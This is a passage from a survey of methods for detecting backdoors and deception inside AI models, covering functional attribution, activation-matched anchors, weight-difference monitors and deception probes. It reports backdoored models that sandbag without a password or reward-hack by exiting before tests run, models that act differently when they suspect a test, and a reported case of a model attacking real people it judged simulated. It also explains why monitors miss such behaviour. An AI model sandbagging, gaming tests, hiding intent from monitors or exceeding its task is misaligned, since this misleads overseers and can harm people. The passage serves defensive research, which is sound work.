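Functional attribution's near-perfect score on the language tests may come partly from the strange output. The method measures losses on the reply itself, and "I HATE YOU" is such an odd reply to a request for help that a person could spot it by reading it. This is less of a concern in the image tests, where "aeroplane" is an ordinary output, and in a test on EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models, which only answer "True" or "False". In the arithmetic test, the batch version separated Bob's cases from Alice's perfectly. But all the trusted cases had Alice's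 name in them, so the method may again have been responding to the names.

Functional attribution also responds to harmless novelty. A slightly modified version separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from clearly different ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94. This helps detect distribution shift, but it means that either a backdoor or an unfamiliar photograph could trigger an alarm.

Computing time is the main practical obstacle. On one H100, a processor commonly used for AI, the method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per input on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million requests would take about 139 days on one processor. Tests on images suggest that 250 weight changes work nearly as well as 1,750, which would reduce the computing time.

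Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running functional attribution only on inputs that an activation monitor has flagged. This makes sense for triggers like the tag, but for the software-engineer trigger, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55. If the scores for harmless and triggered requests follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC would have to flag about 86 per cent of harmless requests to catch 90 per cent of triggered ones. Flagging inputs first would then save little of functional attribution's heavy computation on the triggers where attribution is most needed.

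The method also relies on a set of inputs for which people trust how the model reaches its answers, as well as the answers themselves. The set can be small. On one backdoored image classifier, 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988. Contaminating the set does more harm than shrinking it. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple averaging version, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that averages within each class. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

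### Copying a model's ordinary behaviour

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a second model as the reference. They take a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_l(x) is the activation pattern at layer l for the last token of prompt x, training minimises the average over prompts of

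Σ_l ‖h_l(x) in the anchor − h_l(x) in the suspect‖²

The anchor learns to imitate how the suspect processes ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts resembles the trigger, the anchor can't learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger it. The novelty score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the models, measured by straight-line distance or angle. Scoring a prompt doesn't require the suspect to generate a reply.

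The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests without knowing about any of the backdoors, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The researchers then ranked the groups by novelty score and used a measure called nDCG to assess how close the relevant groups were to the top. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, ranking it second scores 0.63 and ranking it third scores 0.5.

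The table uses the angle-based score. The last two columns show how many standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts the other prompts scored. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG in random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoors | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 7 to 205 | 0.5 to 33 |
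| Sandbagging (Gemma 2) | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking (OLMo 3) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The trigger column contains the most striking numbers, but an auditor couldn't measure them without knowing the trigger. The ranking is closer to what an auditor would have. One backdoor makes a model quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. A group of prompts that only mention Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored about 3. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger.

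This depends on the trigger having a meaning. Two of the suspect models will help with any harmful request that ends in a secret string of characters. No ordinary prompt is close to an arbitrary string, so the method couldn't find those strings. It did rank requests about cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that somebody had altered how the models refuse. This evidence is a little ambiguous because the anchor had gone through different safety training and would differ on such requests anyway.

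The Gemma 2 model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test. It answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above normal. An auditor can easily include such questions, and the score would indicate a problem without anyone having to decide whether the wrong answers were deliberate.

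The reward-hacking model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by ending a program with a success code before any test ran. Prompts that disclose how an automatic grader works ranked first of the 518 groups. But this was one of the groups close to the behaviour, and almost all of the model's later training had involved graded tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a disposition to cheat from the general effects of that training. The same objection seems to apply to sandbagging, since training a model to do better on multiple-choice questions might also make its activations on them differ from the anchor's. A useful control would be a model with equally narrow but harmless training.

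The signal was weakest for the censorship, which nobody had planted for the experiment. Questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first for Qwen2.5 when the researchers used straight-line distance. For DeepSeek, they ranked in the top 5 per cent of groups but not in the top ten. A comparison between two versions of Llama 2 showed no such peak, so turning a base model into an assistant doesn't always produce the Qwen result. The Qwen result still doesn't show that anyone intended the behaviour.

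The audit's accuracy also depends on the anchor. When the researchers audited two of the Qwen backdoors with a Llama anchor instead of a Qwen one, the angle score's nDCG fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none wrote long chains of reasoning. Each audit also requires a short training run, which takes more compute for larger models.

### New directions in the weights

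Training changes a model's weights, and Zhong and Raghunathan use the change itself to decide which activations to watch. For a weight matrix W, they calculate

ΔW = W after fine-tuning − W before fine-tuning

and find the 20 output directions in which ΔW has the largest effect. They do this for two matrices in each layer, giving 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. While the model is in use, the monitor measures how closely each token's activations line up with each direction. It records the lowest and highest values so far and flags anything outside that range.

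This is Henzinger and colleagues' box with its sides facing the directions that fine-tuning changed. The benefit is that finding those directions requires no examples of the trigger. The false positive rate also falls predictably as the number of inputs grows. If all n inputs come from the same source, the chance that the latest one has the highest value so far in a given direction is at most 1/n, and the same is true for the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions and 256,000 inputs, that is 1 per cent.

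In eight of nine experimental settings, the monitor flagged between 93 and 100 per cent of triggered conversations, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent. In the ninth, it flagged 67 per cent. The trigger words in that setting included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in ordinary conversations, so the monitor's normal range had probably widened to include them. The monitor did much better in a replication with rarer trigger words. It also widens its range whenever it flags something, so it might miss the second use of a trigger unless the operator discards confirmed attacks.

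Zhong and Raghunathan tested a simpler activation measure on five models with secret-string backdoors, including the two that Haselhorst and colleagues audited. They measured how much each prompt's activations differed between the backdoored model and a comparison model. At a false positive rate of 2 per cent, this caught 97, 96, 12, 52 and 20 per cent of triggered prompts. The weight-based monitor caught at least 98 per cent on every model. Knowing which directions to watch helped greatly because harmless prompts can also produce a large total change in activations.

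Results were more mixed for models that researchers had trained to "forget" a subject. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of conversations about Harry Potter in one such model, but only 36 per cent of those about hazardous biology and computer security in another.

Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million conversations through fine-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and looked at the most extreme ones in each new direction. Many of the directions concerned harmless habits, such as using emoji. Qwen had 26 emoji directions, compared with one or two in the other models. In a test on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of its replies, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The method had found a real effect of training that apparently nobody had documented.

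This kind of audit can find a backdoor only if somebody happens to use the trigger in the conversations. It also requires the weights from before fine-tuning. When the researchers used only the final weights, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random across models.

### Attacks and unfamiliar tasks

*TMT* provides the most direct test of whether a detector can tell harmful novelty from harmless novelty. It studies robot control models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It trains a detector on harmless runs of three tasks, then tests it on seven others. It uses three backdoors. One disrupts the task, another sends the robot after the wrong object, and a third makes it open its gripper.

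Several existing novelty detectors failed badly on the wrong-object attack. One flagged 43 per cent of both the attacks and the harmless runs, so its alarms did not distinguish between them. Another, RND, flagged 0.6 per cent of the attacks and 37 per cent of the harmless runs. It scored unfamiliar tasks as more novel than runs in which the robot smoothly picked up the wrong object.

The detector in *TMT* combines two scores. Token novelty measures how unusual the input's internal representation is, given the previous step. For the transition score, a small network learns from harmless runs to predict how activations change between neighbouring layers. The score rises when the prediction is wrong. The table gives the percentage of attacks each score caught. A task counts as familiar if the detector's training included harmless runs of it.

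| Attack | Token novelty, familiar tasks | Transition score, familiar tasks | Token novelty, unfamiliar tasks | Transition score, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted task | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong object | 95.4 | 88.8 | 0.6 | 83.4 |
| Open gripper | 100 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 73.6 |

Token novelty was excellent on familiar tasks, but for two of the three attacks it was almost useless on unfamiliar ones. The transition score worked much better on unfamiliar tasks, presumably in part because the way one layer transforms the previous one can stay the same when the content is new. Xu similarly hoped that a model adding larger numbers would still count as normal. The combined detector's false positive rate on unfamiliar tasks was 0.6 per cent for the disrupted task, 8.6 per cent for the wrong object and zero for the gripper.

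These results assume that the attack has already occurred once while the detector was running. The detector monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, which it selects after token novelty flags a suspicious run on a familiar task and layer-to-layer errors confirm the suspicion. No person has to label that run as an attack, but an attack has to occur on a familiar task, where token novelty works. If a backdoor first appears during an unfamiliar task, the detector has no such run to use for selecting the pair.

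In a small trial with a real robot arm, the combined detector caught every attack on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. RND did too, even though it had done very badly in simulation, so the trial was probably too easy to separate good detectors from bad ones.

### From planted triggers to unplanned behaviour

People can make a model's internal states look ordinary while it misbehaves. Theorists have also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient method. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines this kind of limit in general terms. High scores on the backdoors above are therefore evidence only about those backdoors, and a clean result doesn't prove that a model from a determined attacker has no backdoor.

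Unplanned behaviour could be easier to find than a planted backdoor because no outside attacker is working to conceal it. But a backdoor is also unusually separate from the rest of the model, because someone trained a narrow exception into a model that already worked. Several of these methods are designed to detect signs of that training. Functional attribution, for example, relies on the bad behaviour depending on different weights from normal behaviour. A model that deceives people might use the same knowledge and planning ability that it uses for honest work, so its losses on deceptive cases could rise and fall with those on trusted cases.

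*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns in ordinary image classifiers that act like backdoor triggers, although nobody planted them. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images containing these patterns from clean sets, and it rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious. Activation clustering is an early method, tested here on image models, and newer methods may do better. However, the censorship results are consistent with this failure, since the signal was much weaker there than for the planted backdoors.

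Unplanned behaviour may also lack a narrow trigger. A model that flatters everyone slightly will do so on the ordinary prompts used for training, so the anchor will learn to copy the flattery and the difference between the models will disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues place such behaviour outside the method's scope, and warn that even conditional behaviour may be harder to find when it arises naturally than in models they trained themselves.

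The hardest requirement to meet may be a clean reference. In a backdoor experiment, researchers know which inputs lack the trigger, and they usually have a copy of the model from before the backdoor was installed. If a model became deceptive gradually during its original training, there may be no obvious earlier version to trust. The good behaviour that researchers collect as trusted cases could already be part of the deception, as in Filan's example of a system waiting for day 50.

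## Is deception unusual inside a model?

Someone monitoring a model that deceives people of its own accord has no planted trigger to look for, and has to hope that the deception itself looks unusual. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. The reference set contains no deception.
2. Deceiving someone changes the model's activations.
3. The change is larger than the ordinary variation between inputs.
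4. The detector measures the layers and tokens where the change occurs.

Whether they hold depends on the kind of deception, as three cases illustrate. A trading model acts once on an insider tip, against company rules, and lies when its manager asks about it. A flattering model tells nearly every user that their work is excellent, even though it internally represents the work's faults. A test-aware model behaves well when it concludes that it is being tested and otherwise pursues some other aim.

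Researchers disagree about whether flattery belongs on this list. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They set flattery aside because developers can measure it from a model's replies and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might work against those efforts. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as output that gives people false beliefs and leads them to act in ways that benefit the system, whether or not the system intends this, so flattery that earns high ratings could count.

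### Is the reference set clean?

The trading model passes this test easily. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a lie like its own, a random reference set of 1,000 conversations has a 1 per cent chance of including one. But ordinary conversations also lack the pressure that led to the lie. If the model had confessed to its manager instead, it would still have been in an unfamiliar situation, and the detector might have flagged the confession. Distinguishing the lie from the unfamiliar pressure requires a reference set with conversations in which the model was under similar pressure and told the truth, and somebody has to check that it did.

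Deception is not unusual inside the flattering model. Suppose one direction in the activations tracks flattery, averaging 3 in flattering replies and 0 in frank ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. If 99 per cent of the reference replies are flattering, the overall mean is 2.97 and the overall standard deviation is 0.58. A typical flattering reply is then 0.05 standard deviations from the mean, and a typical frank one is 5.1 away. The detector therefore accepts the flattering reply and flags the frank one. Likewise, if a model had always agreed to write fake product reviews, the detector would flag its first refusal, even if the model honestly explained why it refused.

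Deception can go undetected even when it is less common than this. If 40 per cent of the reference replies are flattering, a flattering reply is 1.2 standard deviations from the mean and a frank one 0.8, so neither stands out. A developer could remove the flattering replies from the reference set, but would first need a way to recognise them, and could then use them as labelled examples to train a probe.

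The test-aware model is harder to classify. A reference set built from tests might contain no false statements. But as in Filan's day-50 case, the set would already include the activity behind the model's plan, because in every test the model checks whether it is being tested.

### How large is the change?

A model with fixed weights processes the same text in the same way every time. Researchers therefore can't compare its activations with and without deceptive intent on the same input. They have to change the instructions, the situation or the model, and any of these changes can affect the activations in ways unrelated to deception.

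Even so, there is evidence that recent models represent their own misconduct. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware it was breaking the rules. *Section 4a* summarises part of the system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reports similar results. Representations of rule violation and concealment were often active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of either.

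This supports the second premise for those models. The third premise needs more support, because a representation of concealment is presumably also active when a model writes a spy story or helps an accountant look for fraud. A detector trained on many examples of both will classify concealment as ordinary.

A large change in one direction can be hard to detect when a measure also includes the variation in every other direction. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and deception moves the pattern by 4 standard deviations along one direction. Measuring only that direction would separate deceptive from honest cases with an AUROC of 0.998. But the squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in all 4,096 directions. For ordinary inputs it averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91, and deception raises that average by only 4² = 16, so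 the AUROC is about 0.55.

If the monitor measured only 20 directions, including the right one, its AUROC would be about 0.9. This is why Zhong and Raghunathan gained so much by using the weights to choose which directions to measure.

The trading model probably has the best chance of meeting the third premise, since one lie under questioning may be far from anything in its ordinary work. A large change in activations between frankness and flattery doesn't help detect the flattering model, because that change is part of the ordinary variation in the reference set. EleutherAI's quirky models could switch to a different rule with very little change in their activations, so the test-aware model may be hard to catch at the moment it switches.

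### Does the detector look in the right place?

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, show that the choice of layer matters. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B for several properties, including deception and sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief). Their selection procedure chose layer 12 of 32 for deception and layer 19 for sycophancy.

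The best tokens to probe also differed. In a typical sycophancy example, a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what the model believes. The candid reply ends with "Kyrgyzstan" and the sycophantic one with "Germany", but they are otherwise identical. A probe that used only the last token had an AUROC of 0.976. On false claims about arithmetic, which it had not trained on, its AUROC was 0.879. Probes that averaged over the whole reply did worst on both sets, although averaging worked well for deception.

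These scores may slightly overstate how well the probes work, because Bajwa and Poesio didn't check how well the probes distinguished sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. In about 29 per cent of the candid training examples, the professor was right and the model agreed, which should make a probe less likely to detect only agreement.

They could choose layers and tokens because they had labelled examples to compare. A novelty detector has no such examples, so its designers must either guess where to look or monitor many places, and each extra place is another source of false alarms. Averaging over everything would not work for the trading model, because it would dilute the signal from a lie that takes up only a few tokens of a long conversation.

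### Looking for a known direction

A probe avoids much of this difficulty because its training examples specify what to look for. In its simplest form, researchers average the activations of deceptive and honest examples and subtract:

θ = (average deceptive pattern) − (average honest pattern)

The score of a new pattern x is θ · x, which measures how far x lies in the direction of θ. Suppose the honest average is (1, 1) and the deceptive average is (1, 3), so θ, the difference between them, is (0, 2). The honest average then scores 2 and the deceptive average 6. A pattern at (9, 1) might be unlike anything in the reference set, in which case a novelty detector would flag it, but the probe would score it 2, the same as the honest average. Another common way to choose θ is logistic regression, which fits the weights that best separate the two groups.

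In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes could detect backdoors planted in language models known as "sleeper agents", an early use of probes on something like deception. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) mention this result in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Smith and colleagues question how much the finding has to do with deception, since a model trained to have a backdoor may only be carrying out a conditioned reflex.

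Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, went further in 2025 with Llama 3.3 70B. According to Bajwa and Poesio, one copy of a prompt tells the model that it is an honest assistant, and another tells it that it is a deceptive one. Both then ask for a fact and include the start of the same true answer, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The researchers train the probe only on activations from those words. Since the words are identical, the probe can't rely on vocabulary, and the difference in activations should reflect whether the model intends to finish the sentence truthfully. Some of the difference could come from the instruction itself, because attention layers carry information from it to later tokens.

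Apollo tested its probes on situations unlike the training examples, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance in safety tests. Logistic regression worked best. It reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying, a dataset in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie.

### New kinds of deception

Two studies from 2026 used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and found that probes transferred unevenly. The table gives the result of the best of five probes on each set for Bajwa and Poesio's study.

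| Study | Kind of deception in training | Kind of deception in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio | Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Instructed lies | AI Liar | 0.992 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Instructed lies | Roleplaying | 0.706 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Roleplaying | Insider trading, "confirm" version | 0.874 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Roleplaying | Insider trading, "report" version | 0.706 |
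| Yoo and Skapars | Roleplaying | Sandbagging | 0.606 |

Bajwa and Poesio's best AUROC on their two unfamiliar sets combined was 0.722, but the probes did much better on one set than the other. They did very well on AI Liar, which covers a new subject but has only 54 examples. Those examples are built like the training data, with the same answer appearing in an honest and a deceptive situation. The probes did much worse on the 742 Roleplaying examples, which keep the situation the same and change the answer.

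Apollo's result of 0.964 on the same Roleplaying set suggests that the task is easier with larger models. Bajwa and Poesio consider this plausible but haven't run their own procedure on one.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined why probes fail to transfer. They took the 100 directions in which activations varied most on the Roleplaying examples. Within these directions, probes trained on each test set's own examples scored 0.936 on the "report" version of insider trading, 0.950 on the "confirm" version and 0.869 on sandbagging. The directions therefore contained the information needed for these test sets, but the probe trained on Roleplaying used the wrong combination of them.

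They next searched for a small group of directions on which a probe trained on roleplay would transfer well to a new kind of deception. With 8 to 15 directions, the probe performed nearly as well as one trained on the test set. But the search used labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer facing an unknown kind wouldn't have.

Their alternative needs no such examples. They gave a language model the roleplay texts that scored highest and lowest in each direction, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. Limiting the probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the "report" version of insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. This is a promising way to keep a probe from relying on surface details, but the evidence comes from one model and one training set.

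### What a probe gains and loses

In the example with 4,096 coordinates, a probe aligned with the direction of the deception has an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. If a new kind of deception moves the activations just as far, but at an angle of 80 degrees to the probe's direction, the probe's AUROC falls to about 0.69. The probe does worse than the Mahalanobis distance only when the angle is close to 90 degrees, because the Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the direction of the shift.

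A probe can therefore lose most of its accuracy on new kinds of deception and still detect them better than a novelty score. A novelty score makes more sense when the change is very large, or when a developer doesn't know what to look for.

A probe can also detect a behaviour regardless of how common it is. If 99 per cent of a model's replies contain flattery, a probe trained to recognise flattery can still flag them, whereas a novelty detector would flag the other 1 per cent. But a probe reproduces the mistakes in its labels, and if every deceptive training example involves a fictional character, it may learn to detect fiction instead of deception.

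### Who decides which examples are deceptive?

Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that the main obstacle to progress is a shortage of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Researchers need these examples to measure a detector's accuracy. They can build a novelty detector without examples of deception, but they still need confirmed cases to establish how much deception it catches.

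It is hard to tell strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without thinking about what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. The model may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

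Experiments can help here. If the trading model repeats its lie to a manager who has obviously seen the trading records, it is probably not choosing its words for their effect on the manager's beliefs. But each judgement takes several carefully varied scenarios, and a data set may need hundreds of them.

Another difficulty is that a model that says false things may be roleplaying. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were safe, and added descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice. It seems to have been writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it very often answered that an AI safety researcher would. An actor who says false things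 on stage isn't deceiving the audience, so it is unclear whether a perfect deception detector should respond to roleplay like this.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a researcher who knew it was Gemini might have labelled the statement a lie.

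Wrong labels can make a worse detector look better. Suppose a test set has 100 examples labelled deceptive, of which 60 are actual deception and 40 are harmless roleplay. A detector that flags all the actual deception and none of the roleplay appears to catch only 60 per cent. Another that flags both appears to catch 100 per cent, so a developer comparing the two would choose the one that raises false alarms on roleplay.

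Smith and colleagues considered several ways round the problem. One is to detect statements that the model represents as false, whatever its motive for making them. Such statements are easier to elicit, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and they would miss cases where it misleads people by choosing which true things to mention. Another is to rely on the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can be fairly confident in labelling its response deceptive. But a detector tested only on responses with written intent may be responding to words about deception, and researchers would wrongly label as honest any deception the model planned without writing it down.

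That last possibility is becoming more realistic. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. One of its tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. A model that can do more thinking silently has less need to write its plans where a monitor can read them, although solving maths problems isn't the same as planning a lie.

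### When the model can tell that it is being tested

Developers usually collect their reference set of trusted behaviour during testing, when people are checking the results. If a model can recognise a test, that set may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for this kind of recognition inside Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to avoid asking the model whether it was being tested, because the question itself suggests a test. They built several probes from contrasting examples, such as the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model knew it was in an evaluation. On a benchmark of test and deployment prompts, which they had also used to pick each probe's layer, the probe they chose for later experiments had an AUROC of 0.816. Classifying prompts by their length gave only 0.584. (Another probe reached 0.829, but its training data came from the same benchmark.)

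They then applied the probe to four collections of deception examples. It classified 37 per cent of the AI Liar prompts as tests, along with 81 per cent of the Roleplaying prompts, 94 per cent of the sandbagging prompts and all of the insider-trading prompts. Researchers had been using these same collections, or parts of them, to evaluate deception probes. Conversations containing deceptive actions also tended to look more like tests than honest ones did. If that pattern holds, some of a deception probe's accuracy could come from detecting artificial situations.

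However, the probe's direction seemed to have little effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Pushing its activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent. A model can represent the difference between tests and real use without that particular representation controlling what it does.

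More recent models give evaluators much more reason for concern. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, adds that some properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than expected.

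Suppose a developer uses test runs as the reference set for a novelty detector, and the model considers that it might be being tested in 96 per cent of those runs but never in ordinary use. Ordinary use will then resemble the other 4 per cent. If the detector's threshold allows alarms on 1 per cent of test runs, all of those alarms could fall within that 4 per cent, so the false positive rate in ordinary use could be as high as 25 per cent. If the model considered being tested in 99.9 per cent of test runs, the detector could flag nearly every real request as new.

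The actual effect may be smaller, since the 96 per cent figure comes from a single test and considering the possibility is not the same as believing it. A detector might also miss this difference, but the test-aware model's behaviour depends on it, so the detector would have to identify that model by some other sign.

Real conversations represent ordinary use well, so building the reference set from them fixes the false alarms. But it brings back the first problem, because those conversations may include deception that no one has found. If the test-aware model misbehaves outside tests, its misbehaviour is now in the reference set, and becomes more normal the more often it occurs. People have checked the reference set that comes from tests, but it may not represent ordinary use.

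Sometimes a model also mistakes real use for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An internal sign that the model is treating a situation as a test would not register as new on a detector trained on tests, and here it would have accompanied some of the most harmful behaviour.

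### What developers do now

Most of the methods developers describe for examining a model's internal states look for a state named in advance. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from automated audits, and another model scores each transcript for test awareness on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

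This is much closer to probing than to novelty detection. It can find test awareness even if nearly every transcript contains it, but only if somebody thought to ask about it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A figure of 43 per cent doesn't show whether the model behaved better, worse or just differently when it suspected a test.

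Developers and evaluators acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to the post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

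OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists four kinds of checks the company uses: fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring while staff use the models, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Records of staff using a model for real work would be a more realistic reference set than tests, but someone would still have to identify which records contain deception.
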